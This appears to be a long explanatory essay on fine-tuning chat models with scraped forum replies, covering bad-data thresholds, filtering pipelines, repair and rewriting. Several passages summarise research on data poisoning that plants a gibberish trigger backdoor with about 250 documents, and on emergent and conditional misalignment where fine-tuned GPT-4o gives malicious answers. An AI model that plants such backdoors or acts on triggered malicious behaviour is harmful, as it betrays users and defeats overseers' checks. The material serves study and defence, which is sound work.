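| Human | nah it's just hungry, mine did this all winter. flour + water twice a day and it'll perk up | it's hungry you absolute walnut. flour + water twice a day, not rocket science |
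| Model | Your starter is probably hungry rather than dead. Feed it flour and water twice a day. | Your starter is hungry because you neglected it. Even you can manage flour and water twice a day. |

Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a chat model on each kind, with the same questions, number of tokens and learning rate. Let $I$ be the share of garbled answers afterwards, with R for rude, P for polite, H for human wording and M for model wording. The average effects of hostility and human wording are then

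$$\text{hostility}=\frac{(I_{RH}-I_{PH})+(I_{RM}-I_{PM})}{2},\qquad \text{wording}=\frac{(I_{RH}-I_{RM})+(I_{PH}-I_{PM})}{2}$$

These averages could hide a combined effect that the four separate rates would show. If 20 percent of answers were garbled after training on rude human replies and 2 percent after training on each of the others, both averages would be 9 points, even though neither property would do harm on its own.

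A polite chat model assigns low probability to insults, even those it wrote when instructed to be rude, so the two rows of the table would not fully separate the effect of hostility from that of surprise. Researchers would need to measure each reply's average loss under the original model, using the plain prompt from training. They could then select polite human replies and rude model replies with the same average loss. If training on the rude replies still garbled the model's output more, hostility would be a likely cause.

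Studies of friendliness have already used part of this design. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes, while a cold version of Llama-70B answered 4 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the original. This suggests that an unfriendly tone doesn't have to make a model less able, though coldness is much milder than abuse. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) points out that the shift to new training data could have caused the mistakes, and adds a control model trained on the same data without the change of tone.

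The profanity results also show why the experiment would need separate scores for garbling, hostility and accuracy, with people checking a sample of the answers. A judge that marks down swearing could make hostile data look more damaging than it is. With 500 answers from each model, a difference between 5 and 10 percent garbled would be about three standard errors. Results can also vary between training runs, so each condition would need several seeds. Repeating the experiment on a pretrained model without chat training would also help. That model should assign insults a higher probability than the chat model does, so if they harmed it much less, the chat model's politeness training would be part of the problem.

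## How much bad data it takes and whether the damage can be undone

Experiments with GPT-4o give very different estimates of what share of bad replies is safe in fine-tuning data, depending on the subject of the bad replies and how researchers test the model afterwards. The number of bad examples matters as well as their share, because 1 percent is 60 bad examples in a dataset of 6,000 replies but 6,000 in a dataset of 600,000. Their order also matters, since later training can undo the effect of earlier examples.

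### From a percentage to a batch

Suppose that a share $q$ of the replies in a large, well-shuffled dataset is bad, and that each batch contains 32 replies. The probability that a batch contains no bad replies is

$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-q)^{32}$$

If 10 percent of replies are bad, this is $0.9^{32}\approx 0.034$, so about 3 percent of batches are clean. If 1 percent are bad, about 72 percent of batches are clean. The table applies this calculation to one pass through 6,000 replies, which takes 188 batches.

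| Share of bad replies | Bad replies in total | Average per batch | Clean batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60 | 0.3 | 136 |
| 5% | 300 | 1.6 | 36 |
| 10% | 600 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 6.4 | 0 |

At 10 percent, bad replies influence almost every step. That need not ruin the model, because about 29 of the 32 replies in an average batch are still good. Much depends on how strongly each reply pulls. If a bad reply produces $r$ times as large a gradient as a good one, bad replies supply this share of the total pull:

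$$s=\frac{qr}{qr+(1-q)}$$

In the "nail salon" example, the ratio between a surprising token and an expected one is roughly $r=10$. At that ratio, bad replies supply 53 percent of the pull if they make up 10 percent of all replies, and 9 percent if they make up 1 percent. Real ratios are probably lower, since even a strange comment contains many predictable words. Bad replies can also have less effect when they are short, because the loss is calculated per token. If 10 percent of replies are 20-token insults and the rest are 200-token answers, the insults make up only about 1 percent of the tokens.

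### GPT-4o trained on 10 to 90 percent wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, directly measured how the share of bad data affects a model's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong (only obviously wrong for code). A judge model then rated the answers to 100 new questions on each subject. The table gives the percentage of answers rated poor or dangerous, calculated from the study's counts.

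| Wrong answers in training | Code, obvious | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

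Most of the damage appeared when more than half of the training answers were wrong. Subtle errors seemed less harmful at 75 percent, but a judge model may also be worse at noticing them. The finance and health figures for subtle errors are less precise than the others because each comes from only about 50 ratings.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models unrelated questions that might draw out malicious answers. When 90 percent of the training answers were wrong, models trained on obviously wrong finance advice gave malicious answers 22.5 percent of the time, and those trained on subtly wrong advice did so 38.9 percent of the time. For law, the rates were 29.7 and 46.5 percent. The rates fell to zero once half of the training answers were correct, and the code models gave no malicious answers at any share of wrong training answers. The published health figures are identical to the finance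 figures, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used.

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10 to 25 percent wrong answers in the training data dramatically degrade performance, but in their results they call the effect of that amount insignificant. Their table supports the results section. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company with a commercial interest in demand for carefully checked data, which is another reason to rely on the tables rather than the warnings.

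The share of answers rated "excellent" dropped sharply, but wrong training answers probably didn't cause most of the drop. For finance, the untuned GPT-4o got 89 excellent ratings. The models trained on obvious errors got 16 with 10 percent wrong answers, 14 with 25 percent and 17 with 50 percent. If the errors were responsible, these numbers should have fallen as the errors increased. Fine-tuning itself, or the style of the correct answers, is a better explanation. The study can't confirm this because it has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers. Its graphs use the untuned model as the point for zero percent wrong answers.

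A model can also lose much of its accuracy when fine-tuned on data with nothing harmful planted in it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 such examples as a control. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 95 to 50 percent, partly because it no longer gave the letter of its chosen option.

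Nobody measured incoherence in the GPT-4o mixtures, but the published examples are fluent. For example, one model gave the dangerous but coherent advice to pour water on a pan of burning oil.

### Why there is no single threshold

OpenAI ran a similar experiment for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. The researchers mixed secure code with insecure code, and correct health advice with subtly wrong advice, then measured how often the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

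| Bad examples in training | Misaligned answers, code | Misaligned answers, health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 49.0% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

A dataset with 50 percent bad examples looks harmless when the subject is code but clearly harmful when it is health. Ouyang and colleagues found no malicious answers at 50 percent for finance or law. The threshold therefore also differs between studies of the same model, perhaps because the studies used different questions and judges. Results on accuracy tests vary just as widely, as the label-flipping experiments showed for reviews and translation.

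Bad examples can affect a model even when it scores zero. The toxic persona feature inside GPT-4o became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad code or health advice, although the models still gave no or almost no malicious answers. OpenAI's researchers suggest monitoring such features as an early warning. They also caution that their 25 to 75 percent range isn't a lower bound, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

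Ordinary test questions can miss effects that appear in more specific contexts. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, 22.3 percent of answers were misaligned with only 20 percent insecure code in training. A model trained on forum comments and polite instructions might likewise behave well in general chat but become abusive when a question looks like a Reddit post. No one seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to do with prompts written in the style of the scraped posts.

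Adding unrelated good data does not reliably fix the problem. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chat data into training on bad financial, medical or sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly for some subjects but never eliminated it, and the subject of the bad advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

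### When a small number is enough

In the extreme case of deliberate poisoning, the percentage of bad data can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to teach models of every size to write gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Training the larger models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them.

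This is one of the few experiments in which training data made a model produce incoherent text, but the setup doesn't closely resemble a noisy forum. The planted documents all paired the same cue with the same response, and the models otherwise wrote normally. Forum comments contain many different errors, and most of the comments are readable. The finding that a fixed number of consistent examples can teach a model a narrow habit therefore doesn't show that 250 rude comments will make it collapse.

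*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an effect that depended on the share of bad data rather than the number of bad examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some bad examples had little effect alone but a strong effect once the researchers added similar clean examples.

Clarke and colleagues argue that a model trained only on bad examples can't tell which of their features goes with the unwanted behaviour. If clean examples recognisably lack one of those features, the model can learn to behave badly only where it appears. This effect was strongest at intermediate shares of bad data and required a minimum number of bad examples. Unrelated clean data usually weakened it. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so there is no reason to expect the effect from every mixture of good and bad comments. But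 they do show that testing the bad comments alone can't reveal how they will affect a model when combined with other data.

### Bad examples at the start or the end

The same 600 bad replies can also do more or less damage depending on where they appear in the run. Scraped files are often sorted by date, forum or score. If a script fails to shuffle a file of 6,000 replies and the 600 bad ones are at the end, the last 18 batches of 32 contain only bad replies. That is more steps than GPT-4o needed to become partly incoherent in OpenAI's tests with human-written text. If the file is shuffled, the chance that at least half of a given batch is bad is about one in 80 million.

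The learning rate determines how much the final batches count. Suppose it falls in a straight line to zero. At a point $t$ of the way through the run, it is proportional to $1-t$, so the last tenth of training accounts for this share of all the learning-rate steps added together:

$$\frac{\int_{0.9}^{1}(1-t)\,dt}{\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt}=\frac{0.005}{0.5}=1\%$$

The first tenth accounts for 19 percent. With a constant rate, each tenth accounts for 10 percent.

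Souly and colleagues found a matching pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Later clean training mostly erased the effect of bad examples placed at the start. Enough bad examples at the end had a strong effect when the learning rate was constant, but a much weaker one when it decayed towards zero. A higher learning rate also reduced the number of bad examples needed to produce the effect.

The learning rate schedule affects good data in the same way. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* describes early experiments in which saving the most relevant data for the end worked worse than spreading it evenly. Those runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually. The order should matter more with a schedule that keeps the rate high and lowers it only near the end, because the loss falls fastest then. OpenAI's advice to check the data near the end of training most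 carefully is sensible, but it matters less if the learning rate is already close to zero by that point.

### Repairing a model with good examples

OpenAI's researchers also tried to repair the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They continued fine-tuning it on either secure code or correct health advice, in batches of four.

| Repair steps | Misaligned answers, secure code | Misaligned answers, health advice |
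| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Fewer than 200 good examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers, even when the examples had nothing to do with code. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 batches of four contain 140. On a broader set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code.

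*Conditional misalignment*, a later paper, supports this. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers. Misalignment was close to zero on ordinary questions but about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent, on prompts that resembled the code data. That is far below the 22.3 percent they found when they mixed 20 percent insecure code with good answers in a single dataset. Good examples seem to reduce misalignment much more when they come after the bad ones than when they are mixed with them.

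This fast recovery is consistent with the brain rot experiments, in which 50,000 instruction examples restored only a small part of Llama-3's lost reasoning accuracy, because the two results measure different things. To count as recovered, GPT-4o only had to stop giving malicious answers, whereas Llama-3 had to solve problems again.

Research on forgetting suggests another reason, which is that a model can lose access to something it has learned without losing the knowledge itself. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on one task and then on a second, until it seemed to have forgotten the first. They briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100 percent when retrained early in the second task and 96 percent when retrained at the end. If the knowledge had gone, the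 scores should have been close to zero, because the retraining didn't include the answers to the tested half.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as a combination of a reversible, shared loss of access to many facts at once and a slow, lasting erosion of individual facts. In some runs, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, before declining permanently. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained model, which supports the idea that much of the loss had a common cause.

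As a rough illustration, suppose fine-tuning leaves 95 percent of a model's knowledge intact but only a fifth of that accessible. The model will score about 19 percent and look ruined. A short repair that restores access can raise the score to 95 percent, but the model has to relearn the remaining 5 percent. GPT-4o's misalignment resembles the reversible part, since one persona feature was active across many unrelated subjects. Llama-3's lasting decline might involve lost knowledge, or its repair data might have contained too little step-by-step reasoning. Retraining it on some kinds of reasoning problems and testing it on others would help distinguish these explanations.

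None of these experiments tried to repair a model that had collapsed into mostly garbled or empty answers after training on comments. Anyone who still has the original weights can instead return to them and fix the data or settings. If someone does try a repair, the fairest comparison is with a copy of the original model that receives the same repair training. Any remaining gap is damage that the repair hasn't undone.

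## Screening scraped comments before training

Repairing a damaged model may not work, so it makes sense to remove bad comments before training. Some large pretraining runs did better without filters, but each bad reply matters more in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand. No single filter recognises every kind of bad reply, so a sensible pipeline runs several, starting with the one that needs the least compute. The table shows such a pipeline applied to replies like those in the sourdough thread.

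| Step | What it should catch | A good reply it may remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for deleted, empty, duplicate and repetitive text | "[deleted]", bot notices, "lol" typed 40 times | "Yes, just feed it", posted under many questions |
| Relevance to the post | A complaint about the forum's new layout | "Check your fridge first, it may be too warm" |
| Toxicity score | Open abuse | "it's hungry you absolute walnut. flour + water twice a day" |
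| Usefulness, rated by a language model | The nail salon joke, the remark about an unseen photo | A correct answer in six blunt words |
| Flag for improbable text | Broken characters, random strings, the wrong language | Slang, dialect, facts the model has wrong |
| Reading a random sample | Mistakes that the other steps have in common | Few, though readers disagree too |

### How much one filter helps

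Suppose 800 of 10,000 pairs are bad, and a filter removes 85 percent of the bad pairs and 5 percent of the good ones.

| | Good pairs | Bad pairs | Total | Share bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 | 8.0% |
| Removed | 460 | 680 | 1,140 | 59.6% |
| Kept | 8,740 | 120 | 8,860 | 1.4% |

The filter raises the share of 32-pair batches with no bad replies from 7 to 65 percent. It also removes 460 good pairs, which make up 40 percent of everything it removes. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a filter, because this one classifies 94.2 percent of the pairs correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would still classify about 92 percent correctly.

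Each added filter discards more good pairs. If five filters in a row each remove 5 percent of the remaining good pairs, only about 7,120 of the 9,200 survive. The number of bad pairs each added filter will remove is harder to predict. A second filter that also caught 85 percent would reduce the 120 remaining bad pairs to 18, but only if its misses were unrelated to those of the first. Two filters that look for rude words will both miss a polite, confident false answer. The bad pairs that survive may therefore resemble one another more than the original 800 did, which is a concern because models can learn a consistent error from very few examples.

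### Deleted, empty and duplicate comments

*LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities* (Kahl, Buz and colleagues, 2024) describes a full pipeline for screening Reddit data. The pipeline reduced 7.4 million posts and 82 million comments from the 15 largest finance forums to 53,561 entries, each containing a question, a better answer and a worse one.

The first rules dropped comments that were empty, deleted, very short, hidden by default, or written by moderators or bots. They also dropped posts whose text was missing. This check is easy to forget, but without it, sensible replies to deleted questions teach the model to give advice nobody asked for.

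Duplicate checks should compare replies on their own as well as whole post-reply pairs. "[deleted]" appears under thousands of different posts, so those pairs all look unique. Counting identical replies finds the marker, along with automatic notices and jokes that people paste everywhere. It also finds "Yes" and sound stock advice such as "Ask your bank first", so keeping a few copies of each readable reply is safer than deleting them all. Repetition within a comment needs a stricter limit than in pretraining. The limit Walsh and colleagues used, 32 repeats of the same short string, would pass a comment consisting of "lol" typed 25 times.

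Sometimes only part of a comment is junk, as when a good answer ends with "Edit: thanks for the award". For this reason, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) filtered web pages line by line in *FinerWeb-10BT*. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 pages that had already passed ordinary filters. After the researchers made some corrections, 86 percent of the lines counted as clean. The largest group of bad lines, 4.0 percent of the total, had errors or poor formatting. Only 0.7 percent of all lines were offensive.

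Two people then checked 726 of the labels. One agreed with GPT-4o mini at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and the other at 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They could see the label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Henriksson and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to clean a collection of 10 billion tokens. The classifier kept 91 percent of the clean lines in a test set. GPT-2 models pretrained on the cleaned text needed about a third fewer steps to match the best score of models trained on the original text. The score measured how well the models chose sensible endings for short passages, not whether they wrote coherently. The researchers also did not compare the classifier with removing the same number of lines at random.

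The training software can damage examples even after cleaning. Kahl and colleagues found that their software's default setting, which packs several examples into blocks of fixed length, cut off about 40 percent of the examples. They turned packing off and removed pairs longer than 1,024 tokens. Cutting a comment off mid-sentence makes it a bad training target, which is another reason to check the examples in their final form.

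### Replies that don't answer the post

Kahl and colleagues kept only posts that asked a question. Where a forum didn't tag questions, they looked for phrases such as "should I" and for a question mark near the end. This method was right over 90 percent of the time on a sample. They took answers only from direct replies to the post, which excludes most side conversations but also excludes answers that experts give later in a thread, after asking for a missing detail.

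A language model can also test whether a reply depends on its post. If $P$ is the post and $r$ is a reply of $n$ tokens, the post's contribution to predicting the reply is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log p(r\mid P)-\log p(r)\right]$$

A complaint about the forum's layout is about as likely with the sourdough post as without it, so $G$ should be close to zero. The nail salon joke would probably pass, because "nail" becomes more likely after a question that mentions nail polish remover. The remark about a photo of the starter would probably pass too, because the test detects whether a comment shares the post's subject, not whether it answers the post. A simple rule can flag words such as "photo" and "screenshot" when the pair contains only text, but detecting jokes requires a judge that can interpret them.

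The instructions to that judge need careful wording. Kahl and colleagues defined a relevant response as an answer rather than a joke or anecdote, so a strict judge would reject "mine smelled like that all winter, then I fed it twice a day and it was fine", an anecdote that is also good advice.

### Toxicity filters

The simplest toxicity filters are lists of forbidden words, which can flag harmless text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to sentences about named people from Common Crawl. One list came from a collection of hate speech, and its five most frequent matches included "married to". In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) screened books and newspapers mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. In one set of newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

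Trained classifiers use more than single words, but they can fail on unfamiliar text. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. It gave 0.99 to a Bible passage about food and tithes and 0.97 to a French text about a church bell. Capital letters, archaic language and words such as "army" seemed to raise its scores. The classifier was trained on modern web writing, so it should do better on Reddit than on scripture, but forums about military history or dog breeding could cause similar errors.

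Classifiers also differ in which sentences they flag as toxic. Of the three that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared, one flagged 459 sentences, another 2,155 and the third 2,649. The second flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences the third flagged. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The third classifier removed 0.9 percent of mentions of Western women but 0.3 percent of mentions of Western men, and the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor.

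A general quality filter can't replace a filter for harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to select text that resembled Wikipedia. It removed 15 percent of all sentences, but only about 10 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Deleting 15 percent of sentences at random would have removed slightly more of the harmful ones.

The effect of a toxicity filter also varies greatly between forums. Kahl and colleagues applied one to the better answer in each entry and removed 5.4 percent overall, but 36 percent from wallstreetbets and 3 percent from personalfinance. Some of the removed wallstreetbets answers were probably just the forum's usual banter. Such a filter can change the mix of subjects, so it is worth checking the mix afterwards if the model is meant to learn about share trading as well as household budgets.

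Language models can judge context better than a word list can, but they have their own biases. Henriksson and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic. Their smaller classifier also had the most trouble distinguishing offensive text from the other categories. Arnett and colleagues compared three models with human ratings. Claude 3 Haiku often scored texts too high and refused the task most often, GPT-3.5 tended to score them too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the models harsher, sometimes without reason. The comparison used models from 2024 and at most 15 human-rated texts, so checking any judge against human ratings is more important than this ranking.

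Arnett and colleagues used Llama 3.1's ratings to train Celadon, a small classifier that scores five kinds of harm from 0 to 3. It was 98.5 percent accurate for bias about disability. But about 98 percent of its training texts had a score of zero in that category, so always answering zero would have done nearly as well. Its accuracy was 70 percent on a measure that accounts for this imbalance.

Celadon's advantage is speed. It scored 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, while Llama needed 205 minutes on the same kind of chip. The difference matters when screening trillions of tokens, but Llama would take about 20 minutes to screen 10,000 comments, so small projects can have a language model check every comment.

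Removing every toxic comment might still not prevent collapse, because the polite comments that remain can be worded in ways the model is very unlikely to generate.

### Usefulness ratings

Kahl and colleagues also tested how well a language model rates usefulness. Gemini Pro and four human raters scored answers for relevance, specificity, simplicity, helpfulness and objectivity, with up to 5 points for each. The human raters were on the research team but didn't know who or what had written each answer. The table gives average totals out of 25.

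| Source of the answers | Human raters | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, better answers by votes | 21.2 | 16.8 |
| Reddit, worse answers by votes | 19.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama-2 without chat training | 9.8 | 13.4 |

People preferred the better Reddit answers to Llama-2-Chat's, but Gemini Pro strongly preferred Llama-2-Chat's. Gemini Pro also favoured long answers and gave half marks to the long lists of unrelated words that Llama-2 often wrote without chat training, so it may be unreliable for screening out garbled comments.

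Gemini Pro was better at ranking Reddit answers against each other. It scored the better answers 1.8 points above the worse ones, close to the 2.0-point gap that people gave. Removing the lowest-ranked comments within a forum would therefore be safer than setting a fixed pass mark, which might reject most human writing.

A judge's preference for chatbot-like answers could reduce the risk of garbling, because the comments it keeps are probably less surprising to a chat model. But anyone who fine-tunes on forum comments presumably wants text that chatbots don't already write. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, saw a similar bias when they put YouTube comments through standard filters for pretraining data. The filters favoured structured, factual text and left social conversation underrepresented.

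None of the five criteria measures whether an answer is true. For example, the false warning that the sourdough smell is a toxin is relevant, specific, simple and fairly objective in tone. A judge needs a separate instruction to check facts, and even then it will catch only the errors it can recognise.

### Upvotes

Votes are a free way to screen comments, and they come from people who know the forum. Kahl and colleagues kept only posts with a score of at least 3 and at least 75 percent positive votes. For each question, they also required the better answer to score at least 10 points more than the worse one, which could score no more than 3.

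The human ratings suggest that these votes carry some information. Higher-voted answers were rated more relevant, at 4.7 against 4.1 out of 5, but scored almost the same on simplicity. Lower-voted answers still averaged 19.2 out of 25 overall, so a low score often means only that few people saw the comment. Nobody tested whether the popular financial advice was correct. Forum users also upvote jokes, so a comment like "sir this is a nail salon" could easily outscore a good answer.

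Comparing votes within a thread is safer than comparing them across a whole site, where a high score may reflect a popular subject or a large audience. In Xing and colleagues' Twitter/X experiments, training on popular posts harmed Llama-3's reasoning more than training on posts with no responses.

Fine-tuning on the finance dataset raised Llama-2's human rating from 9.8 to 18.7 and lowered Llama-2-Chat's from 19.7 to 18.9. At most two of each fine-tuned model's 500 test answers counted as offensive. Ratings that high would be unlikely if most answers were garbled, so training on more than 50,000 screened Reddit examples evidently didn't cause collapse. However, Kahl and colleagues didn't train a model on unscreened comments, so screening may not be the reason the models avoided collapse.

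### Text that the model finds improbable

If unfamiliar wording causes incoherence, the most direct filter is to compute each reply's average loss under the model before fine-tuning it. A person can then inspect the few percent of replies with the highest loss.

Perplexity scores depend heavily on which model computes them. In the finance dataset, the better answers had an average perplexity of 10.9 under Llama-2 but 20.2 under Llama-2-Chat, so chat training had made Reddit's style much harder to predict. A filter based on the original Llama-2 could therefore underestimate how much training on these comments would change the chat version.

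Perplexity is a weak indicator of quality. The worse answers scored 11.7 under Llama-2 and 22.5 under Llama-2-Chat, only slightly above the better ones. A comment that repeats one sentence ten times may even score low, so the most predictable comments are worth inspecting too.

An average can also hide a single very surprising token. Suppose that a comment has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.0001. The average loss is

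$$\frac{19\times 0.69+9.21}{20}\approx 1.12$$

which gives a perplexity of about 3. The comment looks easy although it contains a token that pulls almost as hard as any token can. Counting the confident conflicts in each comment would find it.

These flags are better for choosing which comments to inspect than for deleting comments automatically, since some surprising comments are worth learning from. No one seems to have tested whether removing the most improbable comments prevents incoherence.

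### Predicting the effect on the model's character

The filters described so far examine the text or its probability. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, make it possible to estimate how a training reply would change the model's behaviour. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers run the model with prompts that encourage the trait and with prompts that suppress it. They average the model's internal values, or activations, over the replies in each case and subtract:

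$$v=\bar a_{\text{encouraged}}-\bar a_{\text{suppressed}}$$

To screen a training pair, they can compare the activations for the scraped reply with those for the reply the model would have written itself:

$$S=\frac{(\bar a_{\text{scraped}}-\bar a_{\text{own}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A large positive $S$ means the scraped reply expresses the trait more strongly than the model normally would, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. Subtracting the score of the model's own reply matters because some questions raise the score whatever the reply. For example, a question about revenge might lead to a high score even when the reply is calm.

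Generating the model's own reply to every post is slow. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of $\bar a_{\text{own}}$. It scores examples along a direction for compliance, meaning readiness to do what the user asks. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made attempts to get harmful answers succeed much more often. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved the models' safety.

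The study is about benign instruction data, where such a method can find examples that a text filter misses. A toxicity filter is not designed to remove polite, helpful answers, even if training on many of them makes a model too willing to comply. In forum comments, a vector for contempt might find condescending replies that contain no rude words.

The method can only find traits that someone chooses to look for, and *DataShield* measured harmful compliance, not garbled output. A screen for OpenAI's toxic persona feature would probably have missed most of the human-written text that made GPT-4o incoherent. Deletion markers and remarks about missing photos also show no obvious personality trait that the method could detect.

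### Reading a random sample

People should read samples of both the kept and the removed comments, ideally shuffled together so that they don't know which is which. In the example with 10,000 pairs, a sample of 100 removed pairs would include about 40 good ones, so a reader would notice within an hour that the filter was too strict. Bad pairs that the filter missed are harder to detect. A sample of 200 kept pairs would contain about three bad ones on average, and 6.5 percent of such samples would contain none. Even finding no bad pairs in a sample of 300 would show only that they probably make up less than 1 percent of the kept pairs.

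Together the samples give an estimate of the share of bad pairs the filter catches. If 60 percent of the 1,140 removed pairs are bad, the filter caught about 680. If 1.4 percent of the 8,860 kept pairs are bad, it missed about 120. The estimated catch rate is 680 out of 800, or 85 percent. The estimate of missed pairs is much less certain than the estimate of caught pairs, because it depends on a handful of bad examples.

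It also helps to record which step removed each comment. If one word list removed most of the good comments that were lost, dropping that list may recover them without letting in many bad ones.

### A study in which cleaning seemed to prevent collapse

Few studies have directly tested whether cleaning prevents collapse. One, a Stanford student project, followed up an earlier failure. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) had Llama 3-8B answer harmful questions, criticise its answers and rewrite them. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of these rewrites and then trained it with DPO on about 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

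The final model was safer but sometimes ended its replies by repeating "Have a great day! :)" and similar sentences. Zhang blamed repeated emojis in the rewrites but didn't test this by removing them. The average score for conversation fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 out of 10, so most replies were probably readable. The loops may therefore not amount to collapse in the strict sense. A missing end-of-text token can also cause repetition after a reply's natural end, but Zhang doesn't discuss this possibility.

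Zhang then tried the remedy in a course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis, stray foreign characters and cut-off endings from about 22,000 replies, with instructions not to change their meaning. It cleaned the rewrites before fine-tuning, and later the new answers that the fine-tuned model wrote for DPO. The two studies also differed in other ways.

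| | Earlier study | Course project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning | None | Before both stages of training |
| Training pairs for DPO | About 5,000 | 9,844 |
| Learning rate for DPO | Not reported | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Evidence about loops | Examples of the model's replies | Training curves only |

The last and most serious difference is that Zhang didn't report checking the model's replies for repetition, despite having prepared measures for it. Zhang calls the training "collapse-free" because the loss fell smoothly, the gradient norm settled and the model's entropy dropped only from 1.20 to 1.14. Training curves can't show whether a model has collapsed, since Herel and Mikolov's GPT-2 had an excellent training loss while its output was becoming repetitive.

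The data also came from a language model, so even a clear success would be weak evidence that cleaning helps with scraped comments. A better test would be to train one model on the original rewrites and another on the cleaned ones, with the same settings and number of examples, and count the loops in their replies to new questions. The same comparison would work for forum comments, with a third model trained on a random sample of the comments the same size as the cleaned set.

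## Rewriting, down-weighting or labelling bad examples instead of deleting them

Deleting a rude comment, such as the "absolute walnut" reply about the sourdough starter, also deletes any good advice in it. The loss matters most for rare subjects. If a forum has only 30 replies about rye starters, deleting a third of them leaves very little to learn from. The alternatives keep the example but change its wording, its influence on training or the prompt that comes before it.

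### Rewriting replies in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording does the damage, one remedy is to keep what a reply says and change how it says it. OpenAI's minimal rewrites of human-written answers had mixed results. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, went further with maths problems, where a correct answer is available for comparison. They built the training set in three steps:

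1. The model tries to solve each problem ten times. If any attempts are correct, one of them, chosen at random, becomes the target text.
2. If all ten fail, the model receives the reference solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. Again, a correct attempt becomes the target.
3. If those attempts also fail, the reference solution remains the target.

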